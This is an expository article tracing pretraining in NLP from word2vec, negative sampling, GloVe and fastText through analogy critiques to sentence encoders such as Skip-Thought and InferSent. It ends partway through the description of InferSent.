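# Pretraining and transfer learning in natural language processing, from word2vec to large language models

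## Background on word vectors, language models and transfer learning

Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task to do better at another. In natural language processing (NLP), researchers usually pretrain a neural network on a general task with plentiful data, most often predicting words in ordinary text, and then adapt it to a target task that has few labelled examples. Around 2013, only a system's word vectors came from pretraining, and everything else started from random numbers. By 2020, researchers pretrained the whole network, and for some tasks users only had to describe in words what they wanted.

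Classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable is a small task that shows what pretraining supplies. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) uses 10,662 one-sentence reviews with a vocabulary of 18,765 words. Its network gives each word a vector of 300 numbers and applies 300 filters along the sentence in windows of three to five words. It keeps each filter's highest response and computes the label from those 300 responses. In the version trained from scratch, the word vectors start as random numbers, so training has to set about 5.6 million numbers in the word table alone from roughly ten thousand labels. Each label marks a whole review as favourable or unfavourable, without identifying which of its twenty or so words are responsible. From these labels the network has to learn that *dull* and *tedious* are complaints, that *not* reverses what follows,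 and that *the* hardly matters. A word that appears only in the test reviews keeps its random vector.

This version classified 76.1% of the reviews correctly. Kim then swapped in vectors that word2vec, a method for learning word vectors from raw text, had produced from 100 billion words of news. With those vectors frozen and the rest of the network trained as before, accuracy rose to 81.0%. Kim had expected a gain, but a smaller one. But when the same network sorted sentiment into five grades instead of two, the frozen vectors added only half a point.

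None of that news text carried labels for praise or blame. Why it helped at all depends on how a network represents words.

### Word codes, embeddings and the distributional hypothesis

The simplest numerical code for a word is a one-hot code. In a vocabulary of 18,765 words, each word gets a list of 18,765 numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the word's position. Every pair of words is therefore equally far apart. *Terrible* is no closer to *horrible* than to *refrigerator*, so a classifier cannot apply what it learns about one word to another.

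An embedding is a much shorter list of numbers than a one-hot code, and most of its numbers are not zero. *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual mechanism, a lookup table E with one column per word. Multiplying E by a word's one-hot code gives that word's column, which is its embedding. If *terrible* and *horrible* have similar columns, the layers above treat them similarly. A classifier can then judge a review whose key word never occurred in its labelled data, provided that the data included words with similar vectors.

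Similar columns can come from raw text because words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their NLP textbook, illustrate it with the word *ongchoi* (water spinach). A reader who doesn't know the word but finds it near *garlic*, *rice* and *salty*, where *spinach* and *chard* also occur, will guess that it is a leafy green. Counts of nearby words capture the same kind of evidence. In Wikipedia text, *pie* occurs 442 times within four words of *cherry*, and *computer* occurs twice. Within four words of *digital*, *pie* occurs 5 times and *computer* 1,670 times. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is their cosine, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Over the five informative context words that Jurafsky and Martin list, the cosine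 is 0.97 for *cherry* and *strawberry* and 0.02 for *cherry* and *digital*. They picked those context words by hand, so the contrast is sharper than a full vocabulary would give.

The hypothesis goes back to linguists of the 1950s. Harris (1954), in *Distributional Structure*, argued that the more two words differ in meaning, the more the contexts they appear in differ. *Eye-doctor* fits almost every sentence that contains *oculist*, but *lawyer* doesn't fit some of them, such as a sentence about having one's eyes examined. Firth (1957), in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955*, coined the slogan "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" and illustrated it with *ass*, which often follows *you silly*.

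NLP papers tend to cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022) point out in *What company do words keep?* that the two held different theories. Harris wanted a self-contained description of language, based only on how its parts are arranged. Firth treated the words that usually accompany a word as one of several layers of its meaning, and he also analyzed the situation, including who is speaking, what they are doing and which objects are at hand. Word vectors learned from text are closer to Harris's theory, since a corpus preserves the words but little of the situation.

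Context is also an imperfect guide to meaning. In the word2vec vectors that Kim used, the nearest neighbour of *bad* is *good*, because the two words appear in similar sentences. A review classifier, however, needs to tell them apart. When Kim adjusted the vectors by training on labelled reviews, the nearest neighbour of *bad* became *terrible*. Raw text had thus provided a rough representation of word meanings, which a modest number of labels could correct where the task required.

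Static word vectors come from a table that stores one vector per word, so *mouse* has the same vector in a sentence about pets and in one about computers. A contextual vector differs between the two sentences because a network computes it from all the text around the word. Training such a network requires a task that depends on context, most commonly language modelling.

### Language models, loss and perplexity

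A language model assigns probabilities to text. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a sequence of words into a product of predictions, each of the next word given all the words before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The equation is exact, so any approximation comes from how a model estimates the factors. The older n-gram models count how often a word follows the previous one, two or three words and ignore everything earlier. Neural language models compute the estimate with a network. In the version that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2001, the network looks up a vector for each of the last few words, joins the vectors, and passes them through a hidden layer to an output that assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. The vectors were a by-product of predicting the next word, and Ruder notes in *A Review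 of the Neural History of Natural Language Processing* that they are now called word embeddings.

Training minimises the average negative log probability of the word that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that loss:

L = −(1/n) · Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)  and  perplexity = exp(L)

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, work through a language of three colour words. Suppose that a model always gives *red* a probability of 0.8 and *green* and *blue* 0.1 each, and that the test text is "red red red red blue":

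L = −(4 · ln 0.8 + ln 0.1) / 5 ≈ 0.639, so perplexity ≈ 1.89

A model that gives each of the three colours a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. Perplexity is thus an effective number of choices, so a model with a perplexity of 1.89 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1.89 equally likely words. On *Wall Street Journal* text, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that uses only word frequencies, 170 for one that also uses the previous word, and 109 for one that uses the previous two.

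Perplexity scores are comparable only between models with the same vocabulary, and they mean little if the test text has leaked into the training data. Lower perplexity usually accompanies better results on other tasks but does not guarantee them, so researchers have had to test this relationship for each pretrained system.

Language modelling is an attractive pretraining task because it needs no human labelling. A twenty-word review gives Kim's classifier one label to learn from but gives a language model about twenty predictions, and unlabelled text is available in enormous quantity. The task is also hard. Ruder argues in *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP* that a model has to learn about syntax, meaning and some facts about the world to predict the next word well. Ruder also cautions that much of the reward comes from syntax and from words that often occur together, while the signal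 for meaning and for long stretches of context is weak.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

A model with a fixed window cannot use a word that lies outside it. A recurrent network removes the window by reading one token at a time (a token being a word or a piece of a word) and keeping a running summary, the hidden state: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the vector of the current token. In plain recurrent networks the training signal shrinks or explodes as it passes back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, eases the problem with a separate memory cell:

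cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

Here c̃ₜ is the candidate new content for the current token. The network computes the gates fₜ and iₜ, which are lists of numbers between 0 and 1, from the current token and the previous hidden state. Through entry-by-entry multiplication (⊙), fₜ sets how much old memory to keep and iₜ sets how much new content to add. Where fₜ stays near 1, the memory keeps information over many words. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM from each end of the text and joins their hidden states at each token, so each token's vector reflects the text on both sides.

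LSTMs have to work through a text in order, which makes them slow to train on large corpora, and distant words still tend to fade. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops the running summary and connects every pair of tokens directly. Each token's vector passes through three learned matrices to give a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another's key measures how relevant the second is to the first. Attention turns these scores into weights and takes the weighted average of the values:

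Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of dimensions in each key. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network, and a transformer stacks many of these layers. Since attention by itself ignores word order, the input also includes information about each token's position.

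The transformer's direct links between all tokens suit long-range dependencies but build in few assumptions about language. As Qiu and colleagues note, transformers therefore tend to need a large training corpus and overfit easily on small datasets. Ten thousand film reviews, for example, would be too few to train a large transformer well from scratch.

The direction in which a model reads affects which pretraining task it can use. In "The bank was steep and muddy", a model that reads left to right has only *The* as context when it computes a vector for *bank*, while one that reads both ways can also use *steep and muddy*. Making a transformer read left to right takes only one change, which is to set the attention weight of every later token to zero. This restriction makes next-word prediction possible, because a model with the next word in its input could copy it. A model that reads both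 ways needs a different task, such as masked language modelling, in which it restores hidden tokens from the text on both sides. In what follows, *encoder* means a transformer that reads both ways, and *decoder* means one that reads left to right and predicts the next token.

### Source tasks, target tasks and adaptation

The task on which researchers pretrain a network is the source task, and the one they adapt it to is the target task. Write the pretrained network as f with weights θ₀, and add a new output part g with weights φ, so that the prediction for a text x is g(f(x; θ); φ). There are two standard ways of training this on the target task's labels:

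- In feature extraction, θ stays fixed at θ₀ and training changes only φ. The pretrained network serves as a machine for producing vectors.
- In fine-tuning, training starts from θ₀ and changes both θ and φ.

Kim's experiment contains a small version of each, where f is only the table of word vectors. Frozen vectors gave 81.0% and fine-tuned ones 81.5%. On two of Kim's other datasets, customer reviews and short opinion phrases, the frozen vectors did slightly better.

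Ruder likewise finds neither method better in every setting, though feature extraction seems preferable when the source and target tasks are dissimilar. It also saves storage, since one frozen network can serve many tasks, whereas fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the weights for each. Fine-tuning can also overwrite useful knowledge from pretraining, and it sometimes fails outright when the model is large and the training set is small. The main benefit of both methods is that they need less labelled data. Ruder estimates that a pretrained model often needs a tenth of the labelled examples or fewer to match one trained from scratch, although the evidence he shows comes from ULMFiT, a fine-tuned language model that he helped design.

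A few target tasks recur in this literature. SNLI has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. MultiNLI uses the same task with sentences from ten genres of speech and writing. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a span of text from the passage. GLUE averages scores on nine language-understanding tasks, including MultiNLI. The usual dataset for film reviews is IMDb, which Stanford distributes with 25,000 labelled reviews for training, 25,000 for testing and a further set without labels.

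Between 2013 and 2020, the pretrained share of an NLP system grew in four stages. With word2vec, only the first layer was pretrained, and the layers that combined words into sentences still had to learn from labels alone. ELMo, in 2018, used a frozen pretrained language model to compute a vector for each word in the context of its sentence, and a separate network for the target task took those vectors as input. ULMFiT, GPT and BERT, all from the same year, made it normal to fine-tune the entire pretrained network, with only a small output layer starting from scratch, though Dai and Le had already pretrained and fine-tuned an LSTM in 2015. GPT-3, in 2020, made it practical to prompt a model instead, without changing its weights. To classify a film review, for example, a user can give the model the review followed by a question such as whether the writer liked the film, and the words it generates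 next are the answer.

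## word2vec and the use of pretrained word vectors

Researchers had been reusing word vectors for several years before word2vec, but the vectors took weeks to train. The neural language model that Bengio and colleagues described in full in 2003 was slow to train mainly because its output layer had to score every word in the vocabulary at every step.

Collobert and Weston got round this in 2008 by giving up on probabilities. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, describe a network that reads a window x of 11 words and outputs a single score f(x). Each training step compares x with x′, a copy in which a random word replaces the middle one, and reduces the loss

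max(0, 1 − f(x) + f(x′))

The loss depends only on the scores of the real window and the corrupted one, and it is zero once the real window scores higher by at least 1. Each training step therefore computes two scores instead of a hundred thousand. Training still took about four weeks on 631 million words of Wikipedia, and another three weeks after the team added 221 million words of Reuters news.

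They then copied the vectors into the first layer of new networks, which they trained on labels as usual. Accuracy at tagging parts of speech rose from 96.37% to 97.20%. In named entity recognition, where a system marks the names of people, places and organisations, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 81.47 to 88.67. Strong existing systems with hand-designed features scored 97.24% and 89.31. Pretraining seems to have helped by giving related words similar vectors. When a network learned its word table from labels alone, the nearest neighbours of *France* included *persuade* and *blackstock*, whereas in the pretrained table they included *Austria*, *Belgium* and *Germany*. Most of the table's 100,000 words had hardly any labelled examples, because the most common 15% of words make up about 90% of the labelled newspaper text.

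Pretrained vectors could also help systems that were not neural networks. *Word representations* (Turian, Ratinov and Bengio, 2010) added them as features to existing linear classifiers. Vectors of Collobert and Weston's kind raised F1 for named entity recognition from 84.39 to 87.96, and from 67.48 to 75.51 on text from a different source. Brown clustering, a method from 1992, did better, reaching 88.52 and 78.84. It sorts words into a hierarchy of classes according to which words appear next to each other. It took three days to run, while the neural vectors took a few weeks to train, and it led to fewer errors on rare words, whose neural vectors had received few updates.

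### What word2vec made cheaper

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, removed the hidden layer. They measured cost by the number of parameters that a model uses per training example. For a network like Bengio's with N context words, D dimensions per word vector, H hidden units and V words in the vocabulary, the cost is

N·D + N·D·H + H·log₂V

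The logarithm applies when the output layer uses a binary tree of words instead of computing V separate scores. The middle term, from the hidden layer, is then by far the largest. The continuous bag-of-words model (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words and predicts the middle word directly from the average, so its complexity is N·D + D·log₂V. With 10 context words, 100 dimensions, 500 hidden units and a vocabulary of a million words, the earlier formula gives about 511,000 and CBOW's gives about 3,000.

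Skip-gram, the other word2vec model, does the reverse of CBOW and predicts the surrounding words from the middle one. It is slower than CBOW because it predicts each surrounding word separately, but it gives better vectors when text is scarce, according to *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013).

To compare word vectors, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 analogy questions, such as which word is to *small* as *biggest* is to *big*. They trained each model on six billion words of Google News. The older kind of network took 14 days on 180 processor cores to produce 100-dimensional vectors, with an accuracy of 50.8% on the questions. Skip-gram took two and a half days on 125 cores, about an eighth of the computing, to produce 1,000-dimensional vectors, with an accuracy of 65.6%. CBOW reached 63.7% with a similar amount of computing to Skip-gram.

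The team also tested vectors that other groups had released. Collobert and Weston's scored 11.0% and Turian's at most 2.1%, against 53.3% for a skip-gram model trained on 783 million words. The comparison favors skip-gram, because the older vectors had fewer dimensions and were trained on 660 million and 37 million words, respectively. The team's own 50-dimensional vectors from the older architecture, trained on six billion words, reached 43.2%. Much of word2vec's advantage therefore came from training on more text, which was possible because the method took little computation. The architecture also mattered. With the same 320 million words and 640 dimensions, skip-gram scored 55% on questions about meaning and the older network 23%. On questions about grammar the gap was smaller, 59% to 53%.

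### Skip-gram with negative sampling

Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, v for when the word is in the middle and u for when it is a neighbour. For a text of T words and a window of c words on each side, training maximises

(1/T) · Σₜ Σⱼ log P(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), where j runs from −c to c without 0

The probability of a neighbour o given a middle word i is a softmax over dot products:

P(o | i) = exp(uₒ · vᵢ) / Σₓ exp(uₓ · vᵢ)

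The trouble is the sum in the denominator, which has a term for every word x in the vocabulary. It reappears in the gradient, the direction in which training moves vᵢ:

∂ log P(o | i) / ∂vᵢ = uₒ − Σₓ P(x | i) · uₓ

Each training step moves the middle word's vector towards the vector of the neighbour that occurred and away from the average of all the words' vectors, weighted by each word's predicted probability of being the neighbour. With a vocabulary of 692,000 words, computing that average billions of times would take far too long.

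Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the choice among all words with an easier task called negative sampling. The model only has to tell the real neighbour from k words drawn at random. In place of log P(o | i), training maximises

log σ(uₒ · vᵢ) + Σₙ log σ(−uₙ · vᵢ), where n runs over the k random words

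Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The objective is high when the real pair has a large dot product and the random pairs have small ones. Each step now needs k + 1 dot products, and Mikolov et al. recommend a k of 5 to 20 for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. Like Collobert and Weston's ranking loss, negative sampling contrasts real text with corrupted text. It no longer gives a probability for each word in the vocabulary, but those probabilities aren't needed if the goal is only to learn word vectors, as they would be in a language model.

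The random words are drawn with probability proportional to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 10,000 times as common as another is drawn as noise only 1,000 times as often. The team chose this exponent empirically, and it beat both plain frequencies and a uniform distribution on every task they tried.

Very common words also cause trouble as training examples, since seeing *France* near *the* says much less about *France* than seeing it near *Paris*. Before training, subsampling therefore discards each occurrence of a word with probability

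1 − √(t / f)

where f is the word's share of the text and t is around 0.00001. A word that makes up 5% of a text keeps about 1.4% of its occurrences, while a word at or below the threshold keeps all of them.

Mikolov and colleagues compared training methods by training 300-dimensional vectors on one billion words of news and testing them on the same analogy questions. The methods included hierarchical softmax, a shortcut that reaches a word through a series of two-way choices in a binary tree, and noise contrastive estimation, which negative sampling simplifies.

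| Training method | Minutes, full text | Accuracy | Minutes, subsampled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sampling, k = 5 | 38 | 59% | 14 | 60% |
| Negative sampling, k = 15 | 97 | 61% | 36 | 61% |
| Hierarchical softmax | 41 | 47% | 21 | 55% |
| Noise contrastive estimation, k = 5 | 38 | 53% | – | – |

Subsampling made training two to three times faster without reducing accuracy. The methods ranked differently on a test of phrases. To build the test, the team merged words that occur together unusually often, such as *Toronto Maple Leafs*, into single tokens and wrote 3,218 analogies, such as *Montreal* is to *Montreal Canadiens* as *Toronto* is to *Toronto Maple Leafs*. With subsampling, hierarchical softmax scored 47% and negative sampling with k = 15 scored 42%. The team therefore used hierarchical softmax for its largest phrase models, which had 1,000 dimensions and took the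 whole sentence as context. These models scored 66% when trained on six billion words and 72% when trained on 33 billion.

### What the vectors approximate

Negative sampling seems a long way from counting which words occur near each other, but Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that the two are closely related. Take a corpus that yields 10,000 pairs of a word and a neighbour. The word w occurs in 100 of them, the neighbour c in 200, and the two occur together in 20. If they were independent, they would meet 100 × 200 / 10,000 = 2 times. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the observed count over the expected one:

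PMI(w, c) = log(20 / 2) = log 10 ≈ 2.30

With k = 5, training draws five random neighbours for each of the 100 occurrences of w, 500 in all. If the draws follow plain word frequency, 2% of them, or 10, will be c. Training thus meets the pair 20 times as real text and about 10 times as noise. Write x for the dot product of the two vectors. The part of the objective that depends on x is

20 · log σ(x) + 10 · log σ(−x)

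Its derivative is 20·σ(−x) − 10·σ(x), which is zero when eˣ = 20/10. The best dot product is therefore log 2 ≈ 0.69, which equals log 10 − log 5. The same steps with any counts give

v(w) · u(c) = PMI(w, c) − log k

Skip-gram with negative sampling approximately factorises a table with a row for every word and a column for every neighbour. Each cell holds the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) minus log k, where k is the number of negative samples per observed pair. The word vectors and neighbour vectors are the two factors.

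The result is exact only when the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others, which takes a great many. The Wikipedia vocabulary in Levy and Goldberg's experiments has 189,533 words, so the table has about 36 billion cells, far more than vectors of a few hundred numbers can reproduce. Pairs that never occur together have a PMI of minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match. The 3/4 power also changes the formula slightly, replacing the neighbour's frequency with an adjusted frequency. In practice, skip-gram approximates the table, fitting frequent pairs more closely than rare ones.

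If the vectors only summarise a table derived from counts, the table can be built directly, as Levy and Goldberg did, setting negative cells to zero. They also compressed it with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for approximating a large table by a product of small ones. On 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.691 for the best SVD vectors, 0.687 for the best uncompressed table and 0.666 for the best skip-gram vectors. The uncompressed table scored 65.5% on the mixed analogy questions and skip-gram 61.9%, but on purely grammatical analogies skip-gram scored 62.7% and the table 46.6%.

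The table came within 0.0001% of the optimum for skip-gram's own objective, while skip-gram missed it by at least 6%, so a better fit to that objective does not explain skip-gram's lead. Levy and Goldberg suspect that skip-gram's emphasis on frequent pairs helps, since grammatical questions depend on common neighbours such as *the* and *had*. This evidence suggests that neural training extracts no information that the counts lack, though how a method compresses the counts affects what the vectors are good for.

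### GloVe and fastText

GloVe, a method from Stanford in 2014, starts from the counts openly. It goes through the corpus once to record Xᵢⱼ, the number of times word j occurs near word i, and then fits vectors to the logarithms by weighted least squares:

minimise Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) · (vᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The learned numbers bᵢ and cⱼ can account for how common each word is. If they match the logarithms of the word frequencies, up to a constant, the dot product only has to fit the PMI. The weight f is zero for pairs that never occur and small for rare pairs, whose counts are noisy. GloVe thus changes the loss and how training passes over the data, but the underlying table stays nearly the same.

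GloVe uses logarithms so that the difference between two vectors corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, according to the project page quoted in the blog post *GloVe* (2016). For example, *solid* occurs near *ice* much more often than near *steam*, *gas* does the reverse, and *water* occurs near both. The ratio shows which words distinguish *ice* from *steam*. GloVe's best vectors scored 75% on the analogy questions, but they were trained on different text from Mikolov's, so comparing the scores does not isolate the effect of the method.

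fastText, which Bojanowski and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2016, changes what counts as a unit. In word2vec and GloVe, *dull* and *dully* are unrelated entries in the table, and Mikolov and colleagues had already named this lack of information about word structure as a reason why a perfect analogy score was out of reach. fastText keeps skip-gram's training but represents a word as the sum of vectors for the word itself and for the strings of three to six characters inside it. With < and > marking the ends of a word, the three-character strings of *dully* are <du, dul, ull, lly and ly>, and it shares the first three with *dull*. The two words therefore start out with similar vectors, and even a word that never occurred in the pretraining text gets a vector from its parts.

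### Using the vectors in a classifier

Most users downloaded pretrained vectors and put them in the first layer of a network for their own task. Kim compared random, frozen and fine-tuned vectors on six datasets besides the two-class film reviews, and the table gives the percentage accuracy on each.

| Task | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 76.1 | 81.0 | 81.5 |
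| Film reviews, five grades | 45.0 | 45.5 | 48.0 |
| Film reviews, two classes, phrase labels | 82.7 | 86.8 | 87.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 89.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Type of question | 91.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Customer reviews | 79.8 | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| Short opinion phrases | 83.4 | 89.6 | 89.5 |

Frozen word2vec vectors beat random ones on every dataset, by between 0.5 and 6.2 points. Fine-tuning added little except on the five-grade task, where the frozen vectors had helped least. This is probably because grading depends on shades of meaning that training on raw text does not separate well. After fine-tuning on two-class sentiment labels, for example, the nearest neighbour of *good* changed from *great* to *nice*. Fine-tuning also corrected some clearly bad vectors. The nearest neighbours of *n't* included *os* and *ireland* before fine-tuning, and were *not*, *never*, *nothing*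 and *neither* afterwards.

However, the version with randomly initialized vectors is a weak baseline. On the task of labeling film reviews as positive or negative, a classifier that used only counts of words and word pairs had already scored 79.4%, better than Kim's network without pretraining and about two points below the best version with it. Pretrained vectors first made small neural networks competitive with such methods, then moderately better.

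Frozen vectors also work well only if the pretraining text covered the task's words. word2vec had vectors for 88% of the vocabulary of the two-class film reviews. When *Word Embeddings and Their Use In Sentence Classification Tasks* (2016) repeated Kim's comparison on tweets, almost half of the vocabulary was missing, and in the frozen version those words kept random vectors throughout training. Frozen vectors scored 83.8% on the tweets. Fine-tuned pretrained vectors scored 89.2%, barely better than the 89.1% for vectors that started random and were trained.

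### Word analogies, their critics and a theory

The best-known claim about word2vec is that directions in its vector space correspond to relations. To find the word that is to *woman* as *king* is to *man*, one computes

v(king) − v(man) + v(woman)

and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The answer that Mikolov and colleagues report is *queen*. By the same arithmetic, *Paris* − *France* + *Italy* gives *Rome*. They also printed less tidy results. From the pair *Japan* and *sushi*, the method gave *bratwurst* for Germany but *tapas* for France, and from *Microsoft* and *Ballmer* it gave *Yahoo* for Google. By the exact-match rule of the test, about 60% of their printed examples would count as correct.

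The search has a rule that popular accounts tend to leave out: it may not return any of the three input words. Suppose that all vectors have length 1. The search then picks the word x with the largest value of

x · v(king) − x · v(man) + x · v(woman)

When *man* and *woman* have similar vectors, the last two terms nearly cancel, and the best match is likely to be *king* itself. Once the rule against returning input words excludes *king*, its nearest neighbour has a good chance of being chosen. A plural such as *dollars* may be chosen simply because it is the closest word to *dollar*, whether or not plurals share a common direction. Tal Linzen raised this objection in 2016 after finding that, without the rule, the search mostly returns one of its inputs. The offset method also amounts to adding and subtracting three similarities, so *Rome* can score highest because it resembles both *Italy*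 and *Paris*. Its selection is therefore only weak evidence that a direction represents being a capital.

The score also depends on how the three similarities are combined. Levy and Goldberg multiply and divide them instead of adding and subtracting them, and skip-gram's lead on grammatical analogies depends partly on that choice. There is also less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because about 2,500 of them come from a list of only 68 American cities and their states.

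Still, the search does not fully explain the analogies. When Mikolov and colleagues averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one, accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, as we would expect if each offset were a noisy version of a shared direction.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation of where such directions come from. In their model, a word is a list of attributes that are either +1 or −1, such as male or female and royal or common, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the rest. The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence is then a product with one factor per attribute, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With two balanced attributes, m for male and r for royal, the PMI of words i and j is

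PMI(i, j) = constant + g · mᵢmⱼ + h · rᵢrⱼ

where g and h measure how strongly each attribute shapes the text. Apart from the constant, vectors of the form (√g · m, √h · r) reproduce this table exactly. *King* is (√g, √h), *man* is (√g, −√h) and *woman* is (−√g, −√h). *King* − *man* + *woman* then comes to (−√g, √h), which is *queen*. In this idealised case, the right answer wins even if the search may return the inputs.

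Real text is messier, so Korchinski and colleagues tested how well the structure holds up under noise and missing data. In simulations with noise, analogies still worked well after they deleted 85% of the words, which removed over 97% of the co-occurrence table. In counts from Wikipedia, they set the co-occurrence of every pair in a relation to zero, as if *king* never appeared near *queen* or *man* near *woman*, and accuracy fell only slightly. The relation must therefore be present in how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary. The model also explains why analogies work better with the logarithm of the ratios than with the ratios themselves.

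The theory covers relations that behave like independent switches. Its stated limitations include words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) point out that a trained network's directions for the same concept in different contexts seldom align perfectly in realistic settings. The fairest reading of the analogy results is that word vectors contain approximate shared directions for some relations, and that the standard test overstates how exact they are.

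### What static word vectors leave out

A static vector mixes all the uses of a word in proportion to how often each appears in the corpus, so GloVe's vector for *play* combines its uses in sport and theatre. fastText does not fix this, since both uses have the same spelling.

The vectors also do not account for word order. Skip-gram predicts the words around *dull* without regard to which side they are on. Adding or averaging word vectors, a common way to represent a sentence, gives *not dull but moving* and *not moving but dull* the same result. Peng and Gildea (2016), in *Exploring phrase-compositionality in skip-gram models*, tested a version of skip-gram with separate neighbour vectors for each position in the window. This raised accuracy on grammatical analogies from 69.9% to 71.2% but lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.722 to 0.692.

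Adding word vectors works for some combinations. Mikolov and colleagues found that *Russia* + *river* is close to *Volga River*, because the sum favours words that fit the contexts of both. Addition fails for names such as *Boston Globe*, a newspaper whose meaning does not follow from *Boston* and *globe*. Storing such phrases as single tokens solves this problem, but no list of phrases can include every sentence.

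Each new network therefore had to learn from its labels how words combine, and the results of Collobert and colleagues show how much this mattered. In named entity recognition, where the word itself is often a strong clue, pretrained vectors closed 92% of the gap between their network and the best hand-designed system. In semantic role labelling, the task of working out who did what to whom, the vectors closed 46% of the gap, raising F1 from 70.99 to 74.15 compared with 77.92 for the best system. Adding features from a parser, which supplies the grammatical structure of the sentence, raised the network's F1 to 76.06. Their pretrained language model had a hidden layer trained for seven weeks to combine the words in a window, but they transferred only the table of word vectors and trained the layers above it from scratch.

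## Sentence encoders and the search for a source task

Between 2015 and 2018, several groups tried to pretrain the layers above the word embeddings too, as sentence encoders, which are networks that turn a sentence into a vector. Users would download an encoder, freeze it, and train only a small classifier for their own task.

Word2vec could learn a separate vector for each word because words recur. Most sentences occur only once, so a network has to compute their vectors from the words, and its training task determines what information those vectors keep. For example, a network can classify sentiment without keeping track of who did what to whom, but it needs that information to translate. The main question was therefore which source task would produce vectors that suit many target tasks.

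### Skip-Thought

Kiros, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Skip-Thought Vectors*, applied the idea of skip-gram to whole sentences. Given three consecutive sentences, such as "I got back home", "I could see the cat on the steps" and "This was strange", their network reads the middle one, turns it into a vector h, and predicts the other two from h. If x is the next sentence and y the previous one, training maximises

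Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, h) + Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, h)

Two separate recurrent language models compute these probabilities. Their only information about the middle sentence is h, so h has to contain whatever helps predict the neighbouring sentences. The encoder is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to an LSTM but simpler, with two gates and no separate memory cell. Its hidden state after the last word is the sentence vector h.

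Predicting neighbouring sentences needs no labels, but it does need text with its sentences in their original order. Kiros and colleagues used BookCorpus, which contains 11,038 novels by unpublished authors, with 74 million sentences and almost a billion words. They trained one encoder that reads left to right and another that reads both ways, each for about two weeks, and joined the outputs into a vector of 4,800 numbers. The encoders had a vocabulary of only 20,000 words, so the team extended it to 930,911 by learning a linear map from word2vec's vector space to the encoders'.

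After training the encoder, "Skip-Thought Vectors" froze it and trained linear models on its vectors. One test was SICK, a set of sentence pairs from image and video captions that people had rated for relatedness on a scale from 1 to 5. The model's predictions correlated at 0.858 with the ratings. The best system in the 2014 competition had reached 0.841, and a bidirectional LSTM trained on this task alone had reached 0.857. But small changes in sentence structure could mislead the model. People gave "A person is performing tricks on a motorcycle" and "The performer is tricking a person on a motorcycle" a score of 2.6, while the model predicted 4.4.

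Skip-Thought did less well on sentiment. It reached 76.5% on the two-class film reviews that Kim used, compared with 79.4% for the classifier based on counts of words and word pairs, and 81.0% for Kim's network with frozen word2vec vectors. Kiros and colleagues concluded that for tasks like sentiment, a representation learned from even a small labelled dataset probably works better than a generic sentence vector learned from far more text. A later version with layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to stabilise training, reached 79.4% after a month of training.

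### InferSent

Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, replaced the novels with the 570,000 labelled pairs of SNLI. Their encoder, InferSent, reads the two sentences of a pair separately, with the same weights, and produces the vectors u and v. A classifier with one hidden layer then chooses between entailment, contradiction and neither from the input

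(u, v, |u − v|, u * v)

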